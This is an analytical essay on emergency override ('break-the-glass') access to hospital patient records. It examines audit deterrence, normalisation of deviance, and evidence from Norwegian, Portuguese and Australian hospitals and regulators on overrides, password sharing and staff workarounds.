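A hospital can't set p directly, because the chance of detection depends on how many overrides reviewers have to handle. Suppose staff make 1,000 overrides a month, of which 10 are improper, and a software filter flags 90% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, reviewers get 9 improper overrides and 49.5 proper ones, so about 15% of the flagged cases are improper. If staff make only 100 overrides, and the same 10 are improper, the filter still flags 9 improper ones but only 4.5 proper ones. About two in three flagged cases are then improper, though the filter's error rates haven't changed.

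The reviewers' workload also matters. Suppose they have time to review 15 flagged cases a month, choose them at random, and recognise every improper override they review. The last column of the table gives the smallest sanction that would deter someone who gains $100 from an improper override.

| Overrides a month | Improper | Flagged, on average | Improper share of flagged cases | Chance of catching an improper override | Sanction needed |
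|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 13.5 | 67% | 90% | About $110 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 58.5 | 15% | 23% | About $430 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 508.5 | 2% | 2.7% | About $3,800 |

The clerk who fears a $1,000 reprimand would avoid improper overrides if there were 100 or 1,000 overrides a month, but not if there were 10,000. If other staff reason as he does, the number of improper overrides will soon rise above 10.

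Improper overrides might also grow in proportion to the total, so that 100 of the 1,000 were improper. Two-thirds of the flagged cases would again be improper, 90 out of 135, so reviewers would find something wrong in most of the files they opened. But they could open only one flagged file in nine, which would give them a 10% chance of catching any one improper override, right at the clerk's threshold. Review can therefore deter hardly anyone, even with an excellent filter and a high hit rate, if reviewers can open only a small share of the flagged files.

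A better filter helps a good deal. If it wrongly flagged 1% of proper overrides instead of 5%, it would flag about 19 of the 1,000 overrides in the original example, nearly half of them improper, and the chance of catching an improper one would rise from 23% to about 71%. But filters often work by flagging unusual behaviour. A nurse who uses an override to open her neighbour's record stands out if nurses seldom use overrides, but much less if they use them all day, so the filter is likely to get worse as overrides become more common and the hospital needs it more.

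The hospital could also reduce the number of overrides. If 900 of the 1,000 came from physiotherapists opening the charts of patients who had just changed wards, it could give physiotherapists that access by default. Some would then have slightly more access than they needed, but overrides would fall back to 100 a month, few enough for someone to read the log.

Salim and colleagues proposed rationing access, partly in response to Rostad's work on Norwegian hospitals, where, by their account, there were too many overrides to monitor in practice. In their 2013 design, each user has a budget, and access outside her role uses more of it. The budget limits how many records one person can misuse, and auditors can concentrate on the accesses that use the most budget and on people who have run out. In a hospital, however, a firm limit would conflict with a requirement they accept, that nothing must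 interfere with the delivery of care. A doctor may run out only because she had the most difficult night. It would be safer to let her continue and have running out trigger a review.

### How an exception becomes ordinary

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings were meant to seal. Engineers had first found damage to one of these rings after a flight in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but after investigating, they decided the ring had worked with enough margin to make the risk acceptable. They found damage again after later flights, but each safe return became evidence for the next decision to fly. By 1985 the engineers were accepting damage that would have alarmed them in 1981.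 Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the usual explanation that they knowingly broke them under schedule pressure. Engineers reported and analysed the damage, and officials formally reviewed the results before each launch. But the reviewers came to share the engineers' idea of what was normal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on later review to keep overrides exceptional. A privacy officer who has read "patient care" in the reason box 500 times, and never had a complaint from a patient, is in much the same position as NASA's reviewers.

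Vaughan also argued that NASA's structure hid the pattern because information was split among specialists and levels of management. Hospitals split information about overrides too. A nurse knows about her own overrides, her manager knows that the work is getting done, and the privacy office has a log but may not know what a normal night on the ward looks like.

Several common features of overrides would encourage the same drift. If the system shows the same warning for an unconscious stranger and for a patient who moved wards this morning, staff learn that the warning carries no information. If the reason box accepts any text, they learn to type whatever is quickest. Nurses who never hear back from a reviewer will probably take the silence as approval. Harm is also harder to see than it was at NASA, since a patient may never find out that a stranger has read his record, whereas engineers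 could take the boosters apart after a flight.

Management can formalise the drift without meaning to. Suppose the privacy office investigates a ward only when its overrides rise by more than 20% in a month. If a ward's overrides grow by 10% a month, they will triple within a year without triggering an investigation. Schneier's comparison with speeding has a similar problem. He notes that police generally don't ticket drivers in a 55 mph zone until they go over 70. This is a sensible way to treat honest lapses, but drivers soon learn that they can go up to 70.

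The comparison with NASA can mislead if the original rule was wrong, because overrides can then become routine without any decline in standards. A damaged O-ring was a fault however often the engineers saw one, but a nurse who overrides the same refusal every day may be right every time, because the system should never have refused her.

### Fear, hurry and badly drawn rules

Deterrence works only on people who know that someone reviews overrides and who care about the result. Vance, Lowry and Eggett found in *Using Accountability to Reduce Access Policy Violations in Information Systems* that awareness of logging and of audits substantially reduced people's intentions to break access rules, which is some evidence that people do care. But they measured intentions in a survey, and a nurse with a patient waiting may act differently.

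Staff also learn from experience how much review there really is. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2012) model audits and punishments, in hospitals among other places, as a repeated game between an organisation and an insider, which is therefore more realistic than modelling a single decision. If a nurse breaks the glass every week for a year and is never asked about it, she will sensibly lower her estimate of p. On Vaughan's account, overrides would also become more casual, but the remedy would be different. If the nurse has merely noticed that nobody checks, a few well-publicised audits should change her behaviour. If she no longer thinks of her overrides as exceptions, she will hear about a colleague's punishment for "improper access" and not connect it with herself. Somebody would have to go through her own overrides with her.

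Salim and colleagues distinguish four types of insider, and the deterrence condition neatly fits only the selfish type. Malicious insiders count the organisation's loss as their own gain, while benevolent ones count it as their own loss and don't misuse access at all. Inadvertent insiders do harm because they are careless or misinformed, so they may not think about a penalty for abuse. For simplicity, the 2010 model treats everyone as selfish. On most wards, benevolent and inadvertent insiders surely outnumber the rest, and Vaughan's engineers were also benevolent or inadvertent.

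People in a hurry are a problem for both accounts. They don't work out p × S, though an economist can count a few seconds' delay against an option. On that view, an override will draw staff away from borrowed passwords only if it is about as quick. Sinclair and Smith's *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control* describes an organisation that installed sensors to log users out when they walked away from their computers. Users covered the sensors with Styrofoam cups, and the organisation gave up after several attempts at a fix. If staff will go to that trouble to avoid logging in again, they won't put up with a slow override. But an override about as quick as using a shared password is also quick enough to become a habit, and designers can't avoid this by adjusting the length of the warning.

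The economic account is most persuasive when the default rules are bad. Sinclair and Smith heard of an oil refinery where the password to the control room was written on the door, because anyone might need to get in and shut things down in a fire. Users who admitted to them that they had shared passwords had always done so to achieve a reasonable business goal. Sinclair and Smith acknowledge that even attributable anecdotes are hard to collect, let alone solid data, because people can get into trouble for admitting they broke the rules. In *Access Control In and For the Real World*, Sinclair (2013) later studied 52 participants from four companies in finance, software and healthcare, and called current access control practice "dysfunctional at best".

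Schneier (2009), in *Laissez-Faire Access Control*, quotes a paper on file sharing which argues that strict rules can make a system less secure, because users find other ways to share files that are usually harder to audit. One reader asked why people who could get round the rules wouldn't get round the audit too. Another replied that people get round whatever obstructs them, and an audit might not obstruct them. Much of the case for overrides depends on whether that reply is correct. It probably is for a nurse whose roles are too narrow, since she has nothing to hide, but not for a clerk who is curious about his neighbour.

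Bad rules can also start the process that Vaughan described. A nurse who has to override a restriction 20 times a day to see records for patients on her own ward learns to click through the warning without reading it. She may then do the same on a record that the warning was meant to stop her from opening. Whoever wrote the rules is at fault for her early overrides, but the habit remains after the hospital corrects the rules.

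### Findings that would count against each account

The economic account would be hard to defend if a hospital reviewed many more overrides, told staff so and punished the improper ones, but staff still made just as many. A hospital trial of warning emails comes fairly close to this test. If staff kept sharing passwords despite having a fast override, that would suggest they had been avoiding the log as well as the refusal.

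Vaughan's account of normalisation is about change over time, so a high override rate alone is not enough to support it. A rate that is high in the first week and stays level is more likely to be caused by badly drawn rules. Normalisation is a better explanation if the rate starts low and climbs for two years while the patients and the roles stay much the same.

Reviewers could test for normalisation more directly by mixing overrides from the first and third years, removing the dates, and judging them all by the original policy. If the share of justified overrides were the same in both years, normalisation would not explain a rise in the total. Reviewers could also compare new recruits on different wards. On Vaughan's account, recruits learn what is normal from their colleagues, so nurses who join a ward that overrides often should soon override more than those who join a ward that rarely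 does, even if both wards have the same software and similar patients.

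## What access logs and official audits show

Override rates differ widely between systems. At a Portuguese hospital, doctors had to break the glass for 84% of all accesses to genetic reports. In Australia's national record system, staff used the emergency function for about 0.1% of accesses. The gap reflects how broadly each system grants ordinary access, not how conscientious its staff are. The Portuguese hospital gave ordinary access to just 11 doctors, while the Australian system by default admits every registered provider involved in the patient's care. A narrow rule produces many overrides even if staff behave perfectly, and a low override rate under a broad rule doesn't rule out snooping, because staff can snoop without overriding anything.

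### Norway: too many overrides to check

In a 2006 study, Rostad and Edsberg found that overrides were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. They also concluded that auditing the hospital's log for misuse was not feasible. The log was huge, and many of the reasons in it didn't help reviewers. Staff had either typed something uninformative or picked from a preset list, where someone snooping could choose the same reason as someone treating the patient.

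*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for the study. It reports that 12,298 staff, about 45% of users, opened about half of 100,000 patient records by "self-authorisation", another name for an override. These figures are secondhand, and the wording leaves some doubt about whether 12,298 is the number of staff who made overrides, out of about 27,000 users, or the total number of users, of whom about 5,500 made overrides. The share of users who made overrides is about 45% under both readings.

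The figure for records is easier to misread as the share of accesses that were overrides, which was probably well below 50%. A record counts towards the half if staff overrode the rules on it at least once, however many people opened it in the ordinary way. If 20 people looked at a patient's record and one of them used an override, the record still counts.

Yeng and colleagues note that Norwegian hospitals are supposed to check these accesses for abuse and treat clear misuse as a data breach. Magnussen and Stavik's master's thesis, *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, reports that staff could use emergency access to get past nearly every restriction in the role-based systems, and that they did so extensively in everyday work. Magnussen and Stavik also simulated two scenarios in a fictional hospital to find out whether a hospital could carry out the required checks. The results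 suggested that a large hospital could not audit all its overrides, and that checking even a few per cent would be a very big job.

Rough arithmetic makes this believable. Checking one override on each of 50,000 records, at five minutes each, would take a reviewer more than 4,000 hours, or over two years of full-time work. Checking a 5% sample would still take about five weeks. But a hospital could estimate what share of its overrides are justified, to within about five percentage points, by checking a random sample of 400, which would take about 33 hours. The reviewers would have to be able to tell a good override from a bad one, and with the reasons that Rostad and Edsberg found, they often couldn't have done so without asking the person who typed them.

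Magnussen and Stavik wanted to prevent most of the overrides by changing who has access by default. Hospitals had typically given everyone on a ward access to the records of its patients, which included staff with no part in a patient's treatment but excluded staff elsewhere who were treating the patient. Under "decision-based" access, a decision about treatment gives the staff who will carry it out access to the patient's record. If a surgeon refers a patient to a physiotherapist in another building, the referral gives the physiotherapist access to the relevant parts of the record. Magnussen and Stavik expected this to ease the auditing problem and save the considerable time staff spent unblocking records.

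Norwegian hospitals later adopted decision-based access, but it doesn't seem to have solved the problem. For *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) surveyed a panel of clinical users and a panel of system administrators in several rounds, and took reports from a hospital trust's record database. He had helped to introduce decision-based access at several trusts, so he was unlikely to be biased against it. He found that the rules still fitted the course of treatment poorly, that staff needed to use exceptions extensively to keep patients safe, and that nobody systematically followed up the long logs that resulted.

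This evidence comes from one trust and two panels, and it doesn't show that overrides were as common as in 2006. It does suggest that a better principle for the default rule isn't enough if treatment decisions reach the hospital's software late or not at all. Hystad lists improvements that include more training, rules that follow treatment more closely, and easier overrides. Easier overrides would save clinicians time, but they would probably also lengthen a log that people were already neglecting.

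Logs may be more useful for revising access rules than for identifying staff who misuse access. Rostad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons gave them starting points for meeting users' needs without exceptions. Rostad's later thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, drew on audit data, workshops, observation and interviews, and concluded that access should follow the process of care. It suggests using process information that hospitals already hold. An appointment list might be one example, since it shows who is due to see a patient.

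Software could also do some of the log review. Yeng and colleagues simulated a year of accesses at a hospital with 53 employees and tried nine machine-learning methods on them. The best all-round method caught 88% of the cases in which someone had misused an account on a given day, with hardly any false alarms. But the simulated culprits were attackers using stolen logins who, unlike a clerk looking up one neighbour, opened more records than legitimate staff and often departed from the normal workflow. Legitimate overrides also made up less than 3% of the simulated log, so the test was much easier than sorting a log like the Norwegian one.

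### Portugal: eleven doctors on a list

The best figures on a single override come from Ferreira's pilot at Hospital São João in Porto, which has more than 1,300 beds. A 2005 Portuguese law restricts genetic information to a defined group of professionals, and the hospital's doctors had realised that they could all open it freely. The hospital listed 11 doctors who could continue to do so. Other doctors who clicked on a genetic report saw a warning that they were not authorised, and had to choose or write a reason before they could continue. Each week, the clinical board received an email listing the overrides.

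The hospital also decided to make genetic reports look the same as other reports until someone clicked on them. A doctor reading through a patient's file could therefore see the warning without looking for genetic information.

In the first eight months, from May 2009 to January 2010, 135 doctors made 562 overrides, and 182 doctors chose not to go ahead, on 448 occasions. They pressed "No" 44 times and closed the browser the other 404 times. Ferreira reports that access by unauthorised doctors fell from 25% to 14%. These percentages are the number of accesses divided by the number of genetic reports on file, not shares of all accesses. The number of reports on file roughly doubled between the two periods, from 1,909 to 3,979. The number of times unauthorised doctors opened a report rose from about 480 in the same months a year earlier to 562.

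The counts are a better guide than Ferreira's measure to whether fewer unauthorised doctors were reading genetic reports. Ferreira's measure still has some merit, since doctors have more occasions to open reports when there are more of them. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, by Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, followed the same system until December 2012. By then, doctors who were not on the list had made 3,071 overrides and turned back 2,537 times. The last row of the table gives these totals minus the figures for the first eight months.

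| Period | Genetic reports on file at the end | Attempts a month by doctors off the list | Reports they opened a month | Share of attempts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 to April 2009, before the prompt | 2,875 | About 50 | About 50 | None |
| May 2009 to January 2010 | 3,979 | 126 | 70 | 44% |
| January 2010 to December 2012 | 7,774 | About 130 | About 71 | 45% |

Doctors off the list were responsible for 84% of all openings of genetic reports before the prompt, and for 84% afterwards.

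The prompt may have turned away fewer unauthorised readers than the last column suggests, which is nearly half. Some of those who turned back had probably clicked by accident, and in those cases the prompt did protect the patient's privacy. Others may have closed the browser and tried again. One of the three heaviest users made 67 overrides and abandoned 67 attempts in 2009 and 2010, then made 64 and abandoned 61 in the next two years, which looks very much like closing the window and starting over. Before the prompt, he would have needed one click and left one entry in the log. Repeated tries like his may explain part of the jump in attempts when the prompt was introduced.

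At least 47 of the 182 doctors who turned back never went through with an override during those eight months, even if all 135 doctors who made overrides had also turned back at some point. The effect of the warning lies somewhere between those 47 people and all 448 occasions. Ferreira and colleagues also wonder whether doctors closed the browser because they believed this would leave no record of their attempt. If so, the prospect of being logged affected them, but not quite as the designers intended.

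If overriding had become normalised, the table should show more overrides and fewer doctors turning back. Neither happened on average, though the number of reports on file nearly doubled again. The three-year averages could hide a rise followed by a fall, and nobody checked whether the overrides of 2012 were as well justified as those of 2009. Still, the steady rate suggests that the rule was a poor fit for the work from the start.

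The doctors' reasons support that reading. In the first eight months, they chose urgency for 232 of the 562 overrides, said they should belong to the authorised group for 146, and wrote their own reason for the other 184. In 44 of the written reasons, doctors said they were the patient's doctor, in 43 that they were following up the patient's problem, and in 30 that they had requested the test. In another 19, they said they belonged to the authorised group, although a menu option already covered that.

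The proportions hardly changed over the longer period. Doctors cited urgency for 40% of the 3,071 overrides and membership of the group for 27%. They wrote their own reason for the other 33%, and in over half of those they said that they were treating the patient and had requested the exam. Together, the claims of membership and of having requested the exam account for about 1,400 overrides (46%). In these cases, the user's reason implied that the warning should not have appeared.

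These claims are unverified, and people do write whatever will get them past a prompt. But the hospital could check some of them. Its rule was that only doctors on the list could request genetic studies, so if a doctor off the list wrote "I've requested this exam", either other doctors were ordering genetic tests despite the rule, the list was out of date, or the claim was false. The order for the test should show which. One of the heaviest users gave this reason 124 times, and if it was true, each of those warnings appeared when a doctor was opening the results of tests he had ordered himself.

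Seventy overrides a month comes to about 16 in each weekly email, which is few enough to follow up. But another of the heaviest users claimed to belong to the authorised group in all 131 of his overrides over nearly four years. A board that read the emails and acted on them would presumably have either added him to the list or told him to stop. Ferreira left to future research a thorough study of whether the hospital held people to account.

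### Australia: an override with nothing to override

My Health Record is Australia's online summary of a person's health information, and by 2019 nine out of ten Australians had one. Any registered healthcare organisation involved in a patient's care can open the record by default. Patients can restrict this by setting an access code for the whole record or for particular documents. Staff can use an emergency function to override these restrictions if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety.

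The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) examined how the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, monitored this function. Staff used it 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019, about 0.1% of accesses. Only 8.2% of the uses were on a record where the patient had set any restrictions. In the rest, staff declared an emergency to open a record that they could presumably have opened in the usual way. ANAO counted only the uses on restricted records as using the function as intended, and called for more training.

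The one in 12 looks better given how few patients had set a code. By June 2019, patients had put one on 27,215 records, about 0.1% of the total, so staff using the function on records at random would have met a whole-record code about once in 1,000 uses. They met restrictions far more often than that, so at least some of them knew what the function was for. But a restriction on the record doesn't establish that there was an emergency. ANAO's 8.2% is therefore the maximum share of uses that could have been what the law intended.

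The agency had rated the privacy risk of the function as "very high", and it wrote to the healthcare organisation about every use. The number of overrides hindered review in Norway, but 205 letters a month is manageable for a national agency. The agency had a written procedure for monitoring emergency access but none for handling the replies. Some organisations never answered. Others sent replies that pointed to a possible breach of the law, but neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC).

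The agency agreed to review its procedures. OAIC had taken funding for at least four privacy assessments between October 2017 and June 2019 but completed none in that time. It later examined the emergency function, and its *Handling of personal information* (2024) reports 6,557 uses in 2022, an average of about 546 a month. That average is more than two and a half times the figure for March 2019, but staff may also have been opening far more records. OAIC doesn't give the share of accesses that used the emergency function, so it is unclear whether overrides had become more routine.

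OAIC surveyed 150 general practices and 150 retail pharmacies that had used the function in 2022, according to the agency's log. It could not include public hospitals, because the section of the Privacy Act it relied on doesn't cover them. General practices and pharmacies accounted for only 37% of uses (2,443). The survey therefore missed most uses, including those in public emergency departments, where staff probably have the best reasons for an override.

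Of the 300 organisations, 272 answered at least part of the survey. When the OAIC asked how often they had used the function in 2022, 145 of the 222 who replied (65%) said they had not used it. Only 37 gave the right number. The survey ran until August 2023, so some people had probably forgotten, and the person filling in the form may not have been the one who had used the function. Probably few were lying, since the regulator could look up the answer.

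In a small pharmacy, the manager who should be reviewing overrides may not know that any have happened. Fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed access logs, and more than half of those who did had no schedule for it. Only 28% kept a record of each emergency access, and all but one of these records seemed to be incomplete when the OAIC compared them with the agency's log. Even among the 89 respondents with a policy on keeping records of emergency access, nearly half kept none.

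Over 63% of the survey's respondents chose no reason that matched the emergency provision, but only 5% gave nothing but unauthorised reasons. The 63% also seems to include organisations that said the question did not apply to them, and others whose reasons were lawful but unrelated to an emergency. Assuming that all 272 respondents answered and that each belongs in just one group, they divide roughly as follows.

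| Reasons given for using the emergency function | Respondents |
|---|---|
| At least one reason matching the emergency provision | About 100 (37%) |
| Only reasons that are lawful on other grounds, mainly the patient's consent | About 60 (22%) |
| Only unauthorised reasons | 14 (5%) |
| Unsure of the reason, or unaware of any use | About 100 (36%) |

The unauthorised reasons included training staff, looking up a colleague's health information and checking a record when the patient was absent. OAIC thought that inappropriate use was probably limited but might be under-reported. Under-reporting is plausible because the survey warned participants that their answers could lead to further regulatory activity, which gave them a reason not to mention misuse. The survey also counted organisations rather than individual overrides, so the 5% could represent 14 uses or hundreds.

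Sixteen organisations said they had found actual or possible misuse, which they must report to both OAIC and the agency. Six said they had told the agency and five said they had told OAIC, but OAIC could confirm this for only three of the five. The survey prompted some participants to review their own use, and some of them found accesses that may have been improper. When OAIC published its findings in May 2024, it was considering further regulatory action over other possible cases of unauthorised access.

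### Misuse, confusion or bad rules?

Staff who override a restriction without a good emergency reason may be snooping, may misunderstand the override button, or may be people the default rule should have let in. Most logs record these three cases in much the same way. Hospitals should discipline snoopers, but disciplining the other two groups would do harm.

Misuse is the hardest to measure. In none of these studies did reviewers judge a random sample of overrides, so the share that were improper is unknown. The Australian audits show that some misuse probably occurred, the Norwegian log was too big and too vague to search, and the Portuguese figures are self-reported by doctors. This doesn't mean that misuse is rare. A snooper who has to give a reason will choose "urgent", and in Portugal doctors gave that reason for 1,229 overrides. Nobody can tell which of those were really urgent without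 looking at each patient's treatment.

Confusion best explains much of what happened in Australia. A snooper would have little reason to use a function that alerts the national agency to open a record with no restrictions on it. OAIC notes that the function may appear as a button, a checkbox or a drop-down list, depending on the clinic's software, and busy staff could easily mistake a checkbox for part of the normal procedure. Some people used the function to open their own record. Staff also seem to have misunderstood the law, since 65 respondents cited the patient's consent as a reason for using the function, which isn't meant for that.

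Software could prevent most of this by offering the emergency function only where a patient had set a restriction. That would have prevented about 92% of the uses that ANAO counted, without denying anyone access to a record. Ferreira's access-control engine already works this way. Training might achieve the same result, but it would have to reach every new employee at more than 16,000 healthcare organisations.

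In Portugal, the default rule looks like the main cause. The same doctors repeatedly gave the same explanation, often one that should have put them on the list. Doctors also wrote that they needed the reports for thrombophilia (a tendency to form blood clots) and for pregnancy and infertility. These are recognisable, recurring kinds of work, so a hospital can write a rule for them. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law may not match how care works in practice, and that the hospital should review its list. But if the law does reserve genetic information for a few specialists, the hospital can't simply add every doctor who finds it useful.

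The three heaviest users made 394 of the 3,071 overrides, or 13%. The hospital could have prevented these by checking the three users' claims and adding them to the list. The other 87% came from a much larger group, so adding a few more names would not have prevented them.

The explanations also overlap. Suppose a patient at a pharmacy counter has forgotten her access code and asks the pharmacist to open her record anyway. OAIC says that a forgotten code doesn't justify emergency access, so a pharmacist who uses it has misunderstood the law. But the patient, whom the restriction protects, has consented, and if the pharmacist can't easily help her in another way, the system's design is partly to blame. A reviewer who could only mark the override "justified" or "unjustified" couldn't record these details, which are the most useful part of the case.

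It makes sense for a hospital to deal with confusion and bad rules first, even if snooping is its main worry, because reviewers then have fewer harmless cases to rule out. But the hospital might reduce overrides by widening access so far that snoopers no longer need one either. The log would then show few overrides even if snooping continued.

### Access that bypasses the override

None of the Norwegian, Portuguese or Australian sources measured how often staff got around restrictions without authorisation before and after an override was introduced. An override log does not record when a nurse uses a colleague's open session, or when an employee opens a neighbour's record that their ordinary permissions already cover.

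The Portuguese log comes closest, because it covers all accesses to genetic reports, including those by doctors on the list. Those doctors' use rose from about nine reports a month to about 13 after the prompt was introduced. Some of the increase could come from opening reports for colleagues who didn't want to appear in the weekly email, but it could just as well be ordinary work, because there were many more reports to read.

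Under Australia's default rule, a curious employee has little reason to use the emergency function. Patients had set a code on about one record in 1,000, so an employee of a clinic that is treating his neighbour can usually open her record by the normal route. This access would not appear in the emergency log that the auditors examined. The neighbour can look up which organisations have opened her record, but she would see the name of a clinic she knows she attends.

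Shared logins may weaken the Australian log too. When OAIC asked organisations what measures they had in place, 152 of the 272 respondents reported that staff had individual accounts for My Health Record. The other 120 may also have had them without mentioning it.

A low override rate may therefore mean that staff rarely need the override, that they already have access to everything, or that they have found a quicker workaround that the override log doesn't record.

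## What staff say they do when access is refused

Surveys and interviews could test the case for overrides most directly by showing whether staff circumvent restrictions because they have no approved way past them, or do so even when they have one. Most surveys can't show this because few researchers have asked respondents whether their system had an override. A Norwegian study of staff who did have one offers some support for the idea that overrides reduce the need to circumvent restrictions, but its author chose participants who were unlikely to reveal circumvention.

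### Borrowed logins

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*, asked Hebrew-speaking medical staff whether a colleague had ever shared a login with them. They thought people asked about sharing their own login might feel guilty and be less willing to answer. Of 299 respondents, 220 (73.6%) said they had received a colleague's login, including all 45 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 38 of the 66 nurses. The 171 people who gave a number had received an average of nearly five logins.

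The true rate is probably lower, because people who had shared passwords may have been more interested in the subject and so more likely to reply. The researchers sent the form to people they worked with and posted it in Facebook groups for health workers. They estimated that 2,500 people saw it, which means only about 12% replied. If none of the rest had ever received a login, the rate would be 9%. That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the rate could change depending on who replied.

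Respondents could give more than one reason for needing someone else's login. The table shows three groups, with the figure for all other respondents in brackets.

| Group | Had no account of their own | Permissions too narrow for their duties |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 77% (28%) | 56% (25%) |
| Interns | 83% (33%) | 69% (24%) |
| Nurses | 10% (61%) | 15% (45%) |

These figures imply that about 40% of all respondents blamed narrow permissions, and about half had no account. Staff without an account can't use an override, because they have to log in first. Hassidim and colleagues point out that Israeli medical students may change department every week, while registering for an account is slow. These students need faster registration rather than break-glass access.

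According to Hassidim and colleagues, short-staffed wards may give junior staff administrative tasks, especially at night, without the permissions to do them. An override could let an intern do such a task under his own name, though if the task comes up every night, his role should include the permission. Nurses may borrow fewer logins because hospitals can define their duties more precisely, and because they can pass tasks outside their role to a doctor, while a doctor on call may have nobody to pass them to.

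The researchers recommend an override that would give any user the fullest permissions for a single action and notify a senior doctor or security officer. But they didn't ask whether respondents' hospitals already had something similar, so their survey can't show whether people borrowed logins because they had no override.

Portuguese staff described similar problems. In 2008, the year before the pilot with genetic reports began, Ferreira held four focus groups with 26 nurses, technicians and doctors from several institutions. Sixteen of them discussed password sharing, and only four discussed access in emergencies. The moderators' list of topics included everyday login methods but not emergencies, so the difference may not mean that everyday access bothered staff more. Those who discussed password sharing were also not necessarily admitting to it. In Ferreira's follow-up questionnaire, four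 of the 26 people who answered the question about logins (15%) said they normally shared their password.

Fifteen of the questionnaire's 27 respondents said that access control could hinder their access to the system. Sixteen said their record system used roles, and nine of those thought the roles were wrong. Only one respondent had helped to define them. But only three would have opened records to everybody in an emergency, while nine would have opened them only to the professionals giving the emergency care. The relief theory would gain some support if the four people who shared passwords were among the nine who thought the roles were wrong, but the totals don't show whether they were.

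Staff sometimes share logins for reasons that have little to do with being refused access. Hospital staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* mostly said people would share logins because they were short of time or had no computer available. One doctor imagined a colleague getting a phone call about whether a patient could have a certain drug and replying, "Just fix it, I'm busy". The caller would presumably then order the drug under the doctor's name. An override would put the caller's own name on the order, but it wouldn't make the caller qualified to prescribe. In *Electronic prescription systems in Greece*, a 2024 survey, health professionals who doubted the system's security mentioned that employees inevitably know one another's passwords. They proposed adding a security question, but colleagues could presumably share the answer as easily as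 the password.

### A hospital where staff could override

Hystad comes closest to testing the relief theory, because the end users he questioned could all override a refusal. He asked 18 end users from the Sørlandet hospital trust in southern Norway and 17 administrators from three health regions to list their problems with access control. Over four rounds, each panel shortened the list and ranked the problems that remained. Thirteen end users and 15 administrators completed the final round.

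The record system had two kinds of override. With "green-light" access, users picked a reason from a list to open a record that the automatic rules had blocked. "Blue-light" access was for emergencies and required a typed explanation. In August and September 2013, staff at the trust used the green light 33,397 times and the blue light 180 times. Secretaries averaged about 20 overrides each over the two months and senior doctors fewer than eight. The most common reason was internal quality control. Much of this was office work, whereas break-glass access is usually justified by the example of an unconscious patient.

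End users did not rank being unable to reach a record among their ten most important problems. When 16 of them chose the most important problems from the full list, none chose having to ask a colleague for access, and only three chose being unable to see psychiatric records from other departments. Hystad tentatively attributes this to the override. End users mainly complained that the automatic rules covered too few situations and that the list of reasons often lacked the real one. They also had to override too often, for example to check a test result after a patient had left.

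The short list of reasons led to a different kind of workaround. It had no "other" option, so users whose reason wasn't listed had to pick a false one. Eight of the 16 end users considered this an important problem, compared with two of the 16 administrators. Staff used the approved route under their own names, but reviewers couldn't trust the reason in the log. Nine of the 16 end users also wanted a standard reason they could use for every record, which would save them time but give reviewers no information about why they had opened it.

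Hystad also cites interviews that Engum reported in 2008 with 17 heavy users of a similar override at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo. About half called it irritating, and about half said that you get used to it. About a third of the most frequent users didn't consciously choose a reason. This fits normalisation, although people can also get used to a prompt that was unnecessary from the start.

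The clearest workaround in Hystad's study involved referrals from psychiatric departments to surgical wards. The surgeon can open the electronic referral but not the psychiatric document attached to it, and the green light doesn't help because it gives users mostly the same kinds of document as their ordinary access. Staff therefore forward the document manually to the ward's work list, and the software opens it because it now counts as part of the ward's workflow. This was an accepted routine, but it suggests that people improvise when they lack direct access. End users ranked a proper solution to this problem first among the improvements they wanted.

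These findings are encouraging for the relief theory, but Hystad recruited partly from job groups that used the override heavily, and he looked for people with extra training in the access rules. He was less likely to find a secretary who used a colleague's open screen instead, because she would have left fewer overrides in the log. The two panels listed more than 50 problems, and shared passwords weren't among them. Perhaps nobody shared passwords, or perhaps participants didn't mention it because managers had approved each end user's participation and Hystad asked about difficulties with the system, not about breaking rules.

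Eleven of the 16 end users and seven of the 16 administrators wanted the override screen to appear as soon as the system refused access. Without that prompt, some staff may not know they have an approved route, or may have to search for it while a colleague's screen is open beside them. Five end users also said overriding made them feel they were doing something illegal and were under suspicion. Hystad blames poor training, since these overrides were legitimate. Better training might make honest staff more willing to use the override, but it could also weaken the discomfort that deters snoopers.

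Staff can also press for a change in the rules. The trust's report on introducing decision-based access, which Hystad cites, records complaints that frequent overrides were cumbersome. Partly for that reason, the trust gave staff wider access than it had originally wanted. That would have reduced both refusals and overrides, but left patients with somewhat less privacy.

### Staff who go without

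Some staff do nothing when refused access, which neither an override log nor a survey of password sharing will pick up. Andresen and Aasland (2008), as reported by Hystad, surveyed 395 Norwegian doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers. About 27% said that a lack of access had prevented them from doing some of their tasks. Norwegian hospitals already relied heavily on overrides at the time, so some of these staff may have had an override that was too slow or didn't cover what they needed, but the figures don't show how many.

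Faxvaag and colleagues (2011), also cited by Hystad, asked 206 Norwegian hospital staff how access control affected their use of records. Of these, 37% said that work was postponed, and 25% said that staff gave care without checking the patient's record. The only explanation given in the study is that logging in took too long. If that was the main cause, a break-glass button would do little for these patients.

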